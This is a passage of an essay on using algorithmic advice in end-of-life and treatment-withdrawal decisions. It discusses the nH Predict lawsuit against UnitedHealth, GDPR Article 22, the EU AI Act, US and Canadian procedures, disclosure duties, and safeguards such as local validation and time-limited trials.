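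A rule that lets staff overrule the system also has to work under pressure. A doctor who overrules advice to stop treatment may have to justify the cost of another week in intensive care, while one who follows it can cite the system's record as a defence. If overruling takes an hour of paperwork and agreeing takes one click, doctors will tend to agree even if nobody has told them to defer to the system.

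### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth centres on allegations of this kind of pressure. It involves nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. The case concerns insurance cover for rehabilitation and nursing-home care, not advice to forgo life-prolonging treatment, and a patient who loses cover may still receive the care if somebody else pays. It is relevant because the two sides disagree about whether people or the algorithm made the decisions.

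The families of two deceased policyholders sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One of the policyholders, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days although he still needed care, and his family paid for it until he died the following year. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined those who missed it. If that is true, the staff reviewing each case had very little freedom to disagree with the prediction.

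UnitedHealth denies this and says that nH Predict is only a guide to what help a patient may need. It says the company's medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's rules.

The most widely repeated allegation is that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%. The plaintiffs base this figure on appeals, saying that more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients challenged were reversed. But they also say in the complaint that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800 again. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The reversals do suggest that reviewers outside the original process caught mistakes that its own reviewers had let through.

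In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee used UnitedHealth's own records to show that the company denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests a link, but the subcommittee did not show that nH Predict caused the rise.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go forward, and dismissed the others because federal Medicare law displaces them. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the contract claim depends on whether they did. Tunheim allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence about this, but did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced the reviewers, how often its estimates were wrong, or whether employees could safely depart from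 them.

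## What should be required before anyone acts on the advice

Unlike UnitedHealth's customers, Alice has no written promise about who will make the decision, so she would have to rely on general law. Legislators wrote much of that law with lenders, employers and insurers in mind, and it fits her case badly.

### What Alice could demand under current law

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For a decision based on health data, however, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit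 consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Giving up chemotherapy would affect Alice significantly, but it is doubtful that anyone has made a decision about her "solely" by automated means. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention (*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*). Bob intervened if reading the output and repeating it counts as intervention. Under British law, the test is now whether a person's involvement was "meaningful". According to the unofficial copy in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means evaluating a person automatically from her data. Bob's involvement seems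 slight by that test, since he favoured chemotherapy but recommended against it because of the algorithm's record.

The Court of Justice of the EU has closed a loophole in Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a lender a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the lender turned her down. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender had counted as the decision-maker, the woman could not have found out how the score worked, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her and the lender would not have known. Alice could likewise be unable to get an explanation from either Bob or the algorithm's developers.

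Her case differs because the lender could refuse the loan, while nobody is refusing her chemotherapy. The ruling is a better fit for a hospital that stops ventilation when a model puts the chance of survival below 5%. Banks almost always refused a loan when SCHUFA's score was too low. If doctors followed the 5% rule as regularly, a court might well treat the forecast as the decision. But the ruling concerned credit, and nobody knows whether judges would extend it to medicine.

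A person covered by Article 22 can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court explained this right in a case where an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm responsible cannot just hand over the algorithm, but must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

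This is a right to an explanation. An argument written by a second system, as in Justifiable AI, would not satisfy it, because the argument's reasons may not be the ones the algorithm used. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. A hospital could do that even with a black box, by removing the spread to Alice's liver from a copy of her record and running the algorithm again. The hospital still couldn't describe how the algorithm combined her data, and no court has ruled on whether this partial answer would be enough.

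The existing Article 22 of the GDPR still applies because the EU has not finished revising the regulation. The European Commission proposed changes to the article, but in March the campaign group EDRi found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop them (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to a November summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

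#### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. Software that guides treatment will usually count as high-risk, because EU law requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device. Article 14 would therefore cover Alice's algorithm, but it places duties on developers and gives Alice no right to demand anything from Bob. Bob could already override the algorithm, though he has difficulty knowing when he should.

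Article 86 gives someone who suffers from a decision based on certain high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right covers only uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare. Advice on cancer treatment isn't on the list, so Alice would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Theo's parents might have one if a public authority used AI to decide that he no longer qualified for his expensive drug.

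The high-risk duties have not started yet. Amendments postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Alice has months to live, so Article 14 will take effect too late for her.

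#### American law

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to review requests for care. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The software must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. The law does not cover Bob's advice, but if Alice chose chemotherapy and her insurer refused to pay, she could insist that a qualified person make the decision, and then challenge it through the state's independent medical review. The law would probably not have helped the UnitedHealth policyholders even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare plans.

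The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. A 2016 law exempts software that advises doctors only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but the law still contains this test. Bob cannot review the basis for the advice, so Alice's algorithm would count as a device, and the FDA could require its makers to show that it was safe and effective. That would give Alice some assurance about the algorithm but no right to an explanation, because the FDA can authorise black-box algorithms.

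Doctors can examine every weight in the Amsterdam model of decisions to continue or withdraw treatment. Oddly, the test might exempt a similar American product from device regulation because doctors can read it, and no regulator would then have to check how accurate its predictions were.

Alice could also sue for negligence if the advice harmed her. Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, discuss the reverse case, in which a doctor overrides a system and the patient is harmed. The patient would have to show that she lost the chance of a better outcome because the doctor failed to interpret the system's recommendation properly. Lysaght and colleagues describe such claims as untested. They add that courts in Singapore apply a different standard to a doctor's advice than to diagnosis and treatment, so liability there may depend on the stage at which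 the doctor used the system.

### Procedures for disputed withdrawal

Different rules apply when a doctor wants to stop treatment and the patient's family does not. The American Medical Association's procedure, as Prince and colleagues summarise it, begins with discussion and has five steps for resolving the dispute. If these fail, the doctor refers the case to an ethics committee, then tries to transfer the patient to another institution, and finally may stop treatment.

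A forecast or a predicted preference would be most useful during the discussions, while the two sides compare what they expect to happen and what the patient would have wanted. At that stage, either side can question the prediction, and nobody has committed to acting on it.

Prince and colleagues also describe negotiation software such as Family Winner, which asks divorcing couples to rank disputed items by how much they value them and then suggests a division. A couple can trade the house for the pension, but a doctor and a family who disagree about a ventilator have much less to trade, although they could bargain over the length of a time-limited trial. Prince and colleagues cite a study suggesting that such tools may suit only people with high emotional intelligence, which is a lot to expect of a dying patient's relatives.

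In Texas a hospital can end the dispute itself. The procedure, in force since September 2023, covers patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions. An ethics or medical committee reviews the case, and the family must have at least seven days' notice of the meeting. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days while it tries to arrange a transfer, after which it may stop treatment. A court can extend the period if another provider is likely to accept the patient.

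A machine's output would matter most in the committee's decision. Texas law forbids the committee to judge the patient's quality of life, which should rule out a recommendation based on QALYs. A bare forecast of death would probably be acceptable. But the family would have little opportunity to correct a wrong forecast afterwards, because the court considering an extension asks whether a transfer is likely, not whether the patient's chance was really 4%.

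Families have a stronger position in Ontario, where doctors need consent to withdraw life-prolonging treatment, as the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013). A doctor who thinks a surrogate is refusing consent for the wrong reasons can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal. The board asks whether the surrogate has followed the wishes the patient expressed while capable or, if no such wishes apply, the patient's best interests. A preference predictor's output is not an expressed wish, so at most the board could treat it as evidence of the patient's values when considering best interests.

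Critics cited by Prince and colleagues say that ethics committees often just move the decision from one group of doctors to another, without outside review. AI could make this worse if the treating doctor and the committee both consult the same model. A wrong forecast will then mislead both, and the family will think the two reached the same conclusion independently.

### Whether patients must be told

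Bob told Alice about the algorithm, as most people writing about medical AI think he had to. Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, says patients must be fully aware of how AI contributes to their care, including its limitations, and of their right to seek a second opinion. Since September 2025, a Texas law, SB 1188, has required practitioners who use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record to tell the patient they are using it. The AI Act also requires organisations to inform people about some high-risk systems, but only for the uses listed in its annex, so this duty would probably not cover Alice.

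In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that doctors have no general duty to tell patients that they use it. He asks whether it is wrong for a doctor not to tell the patient, and leaves open whether telling them would be better. He considers only systems that support a doctor's decision and stop learning once in use. He rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose.

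The first argument for disclosure is that a system may be biased, or may work worse in a new hospital, and patients should be able to refuse that risk. Hatherley replies that a hospital should not use a system with serious risks of this kind, or should give it only a narrow role. He argues that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers, and he fears that a hospital could defend a bad system by saying that it had told everyone. He also thinks it inconsistent to demand warnings about biased algorithms when doctors do not warn patients about their own unconscious biases.

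Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm think patients must be told when AI is involved in their diagnosis or treatment planning, because they have a right to refuse it and can't do so without knowing about it. They base this right on patients being entitled to act on rational concerns about the future of society, such as AI taking control of important institutions. Hatherley answers that people also have rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs, but have no right to opt out of it. As AI becomes part of ordinary scanners, hospitals would also have to keep a second set of machines for patients who refused it.

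Another argument depends on informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose "material" information, meaning roughly what a reasonable patient would consider relevant to her decision. Jessica Findley and others argue that the use of AI is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley objects that in a homophobic society many patients might decide differently if they knew their doctor was gay, yet the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He also follows the legal scholar Glenn Cohen in comparing AI to the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and last 30 patients that a doctor draws on for her advice and doesn't have to list. Lysaght and colleagues find it unclear how much information about an algorithm, its limits and its influence on the doctor would count as material.

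The last argument is that a system may threaten the patient's autonomy, because it may contain values the patient does not share and the doctor may be unable to explain its output. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too. He thinks the threat from a system's values is negligible if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options properly. Telling the patient that a black box was used would not solve the problem of explanation, because the doctor still couldn't explain what it did.

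These replies are good objections to a duty to mention every use of AI. If a program had flagged a shadow on Alice's scan and Bob had confirmed it himself, he would hardly need to tell her. But Hatherley assumes that the system only assists the doctor, and Bob followed it against his own judgment. Hatherley could say that this was Bob's real mistake. But once Bob had made it, keeping quiet would have misled Alice, because she would have thought the advice was his own opinion. He would have misled her just as much by giving her a colleague's opinion in place of his own without telling her.

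The homophobia example shows that patients' reactions alone can't make a fact material. Alice has a better reason for wanting to know about the algorithm. It maximised quality-adjusted life years and had no information about her granddaughter, and both facts bear directly on whether the advice suits her. Telling her only that "AI was used in your care" would leave them out. When a system has changed a doctor's advice, a sensible duty would require him to say what the system is designed to achieve, what it doesn't take into account and what he would have advised without it.

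### What each position would require

The table below compares nine safeguards across the five positions. "Yes" means the position needs the safeguard, "helps" means its supporters have reason to want it if it improves decisions, and "no" means they have no particular reason to ask for it. Few supporters have discussed all nine, so many entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Safeguard | Proven accuracy | Explanation | Justification | Predicted choice | No machine advice | Needed by |
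|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for forecasts | 5 |
| Stated objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for forecasts | 5 |
| Record of output and decision | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Right of appeal | Helps | Yes | Yes | Helps | Yes | 3 |
| Justification in the patient's terms | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, from a person | 2 |
| Explanation | Helps | Yes | No | Helps | No | 1 |
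| Reviewer who judges first without the output | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Yes | 1 |
| Second opinion on disagreement | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | 0 |
| Time-limited trial | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | 0 |

A survival forecast should be validated in the hospital that will use it, since even people who reject machine advice would want it to be right for the patients there. Prince and colleagues point out that most of the data used to train medical AI is in English and comes from American clinics, where the available treatments, culture and living conditions may differ from those elsewhere. They suggest a period of testing in real use, because doctors may misread or distrust even an accurate output. For advice to stop treatment, the hospital should report separately how often the system was right when it disagreed with doctors, and should include patients whose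 treatment continued regardless of the forecast.

Stating the system's objective takes very little effort. The screen could show whether the system maximises QALYs, predicts what doctors would do, or predicts what the patient would have chosen. Someone who cares only about accuracy needs this information as much as anyone, to know what the system's score measures. Muralidharan and colleagues would also want a justification.

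The five positions disagree most about explanation and justification. None strictly requires a second opinion or a time-limited trial, but supporters of all five have reason to want both, so a hospital could adopt these two measures without first settling what patients are owed.

Safeguards also take time. Prince and colleagues say that AI should not significantly increase staff workload, and that hospitals should provide training and legal protection for its users. The protection should cover doctors who override the system as well as those who follow it. Otherwise a doctor afraid of being sued will choose whichever course is easier to defend. A record of her reasons would help her defend either choice.

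### Which requirements rest on evidence

Local validation has good evidence behind it. The rule for spotting frailty from photographs, for example, flagged a much larger share of patients in the Netherlands than in Boston. Asking doctors to judge before they see the output is also supported by evidence, but only from experiments on skin disease, in which people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. Nobody has tested this with decisions to stop treatment. The case for a second opinion is based on calculation, and it fails if the second doctor isn't accurate enough on the difficult cases she would be sent.

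Hospitals could drop most of these measures if trials showed they made no difference. But people who reject machine advice would still keep the doctor's own first judgment, because they think whoever gives the advice must be able to vouch for it.

The patient's claim to a justification rests on principle. An experiment can show whether people who receive reasons make better or worse decisions, but not whether Alice is entitled to reasons for advice about her own body. If giving reasons made decisions slightly less accurate, Muralidharan and colleagues could still say that doctors owe Alice reasons, while London would have to object. A right of appeal also rests mainly on principle, though appeals uncover mistakes too.

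There is only weak evidence that explanations help doctors catch wrong advice. Fairness is a stronger reason to require them, especially when a hospital overrules a family or gives a scarce treatment to someone else. Evidence also supports a time-limited trial of treatment after cardiac arrest, because some patients wake late.

### Alice

Suppose Bob's hospital had adopted all the safeguards except an explanation, which nobody can give for this algorithm. Alice's case might go as follows:

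1. Bob examines Alice and writes down that he favours chemotherapy, and why, before he sees any output.
2. He runs the algorithm. The screen recommends palliative care, and says that the system maximises QALYs and has no information about personal goals. It also shows how often the system has been right, by that standard, when it disagreed with the hospital's doctors.
3. Because Bob and the algorithm disagree, another oncologist reviews the case without knowing what either of them recommended. She estimates how long Alice would live and how ill she would feel with each treatment.
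4. Bob gives Alice the forecasts and asks what matters to her. He tells her what the algorithm recommended, what it left out and what he thinks himself.
5. Alice chooses chemotherapy, and they agree to review it after six weeks.

If the second oncologist noticed signs that chemotherapy would fail early, Alice might decide that she would miss the birth either way and prefer to be comfortable. Bob would then be giving her a reason based on her prognosis and her own goal, and he could defend it himself.

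A time-limited trial of chemotherapy suits Alice well because she can stop if it makes her miserable or a scan shows that it isn't working. If she tries palliative care alone for six weeks first, she may become too weak to start chemotherapy. She can also receive care for her symptoms during chemotherapy, so the choice is less stark than the algorithm's output suggests. She would need a right of appeal only if an insurer or hospital refused the treatment, since she can already reject Bob's advice.

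People who want an explanation would still be dissatisfied, because nobody knows how the algorithm reached its output. Chan would accept the arrangement, since Bob leaves the choice to Alice. People who reject machine advice would remove the recommendation from the screen and keep only the forecasts. Alice would lose little if the hospital did this, because she bases her choice on the forecasts and her own wish to be at the birth.

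### An unconscious patient with no family

A hypothetical 60-year-old man is on a ventilator after a cardiac arrest. He has no advance directive, and the hospital can't find any relatives or friends. A model estimates that he has a 4% chance of leaving hospital alive, and a preference predictor estimates a 70% chance that he would refuse further treatment.

Somebody has to represent him, and the law on this varies. In Texas, a second doctor, who is either not involved in his care or a member of the ethics committee, must agree to a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. In Ontario, a public official, the Public Guardian and Trustee, decides in place of a relative. English hospitals must generally appoint an independent advocate before they make a serious treatment decision for someone like him. The representative should look for evidence about the man himself, perhaps from his family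 doctor or old hospital notes, before looking at a prediction.

Several safeguards work differently when the patient can't use them himself. He can't consent to an automated decision, so under the GDPR a European hospital that based the decision solely on the two figures would need a law authorising it. He can't hear a justification, so his representative has to test it for him. A right of appeal would be useless to him unless somebody else could exercise it. Hardly any of UnitedHealth's policyholders appealed, according to the complaint, even though most of them could at least have made a phone call. If a patient has nobody to appeal on his behalf, an independent review should therefore happen automatically before treatment stops.

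If a wrong stop is three times as bad as a wrong continuation, then by the earlier arithmetic 70% is too low for doctors to rely on the prediction alone. They would need a figure above 75%. They would also need evidence that the predictor is well calibrated, and researchers have tested even the Swiss predictor on only one survey question.

Prince and colleagues think a predicted preference should be only one part of such a decision. They think doctors should also consider the patient's future well-being, including the relationships he could still have, and that this matters most when the prediction favours limiting treatment. That seems right here, because a mistake would be fatal and no relative would be there to notice it. Doctors should be similarly cautious about the 4% forecast, since the model may have learned from patients who died because their treatment was withdrawn.

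His doctors should normally continue treatment for an agreed period and repeat the tests. The period needs an end, because the man may well be someone who would have hated every day of it. When it ends, two doctors who have not seen either figure should assess him separately and record what they think. If both find that he has almost no chance of waking, and his representative knows of nothing to suggest he would want to go on, the prediction adds some support for stopping. If either doctor sees signs of recovery, a 70% guess about his wishes is not a good enough reason to withdraw the ventilator.
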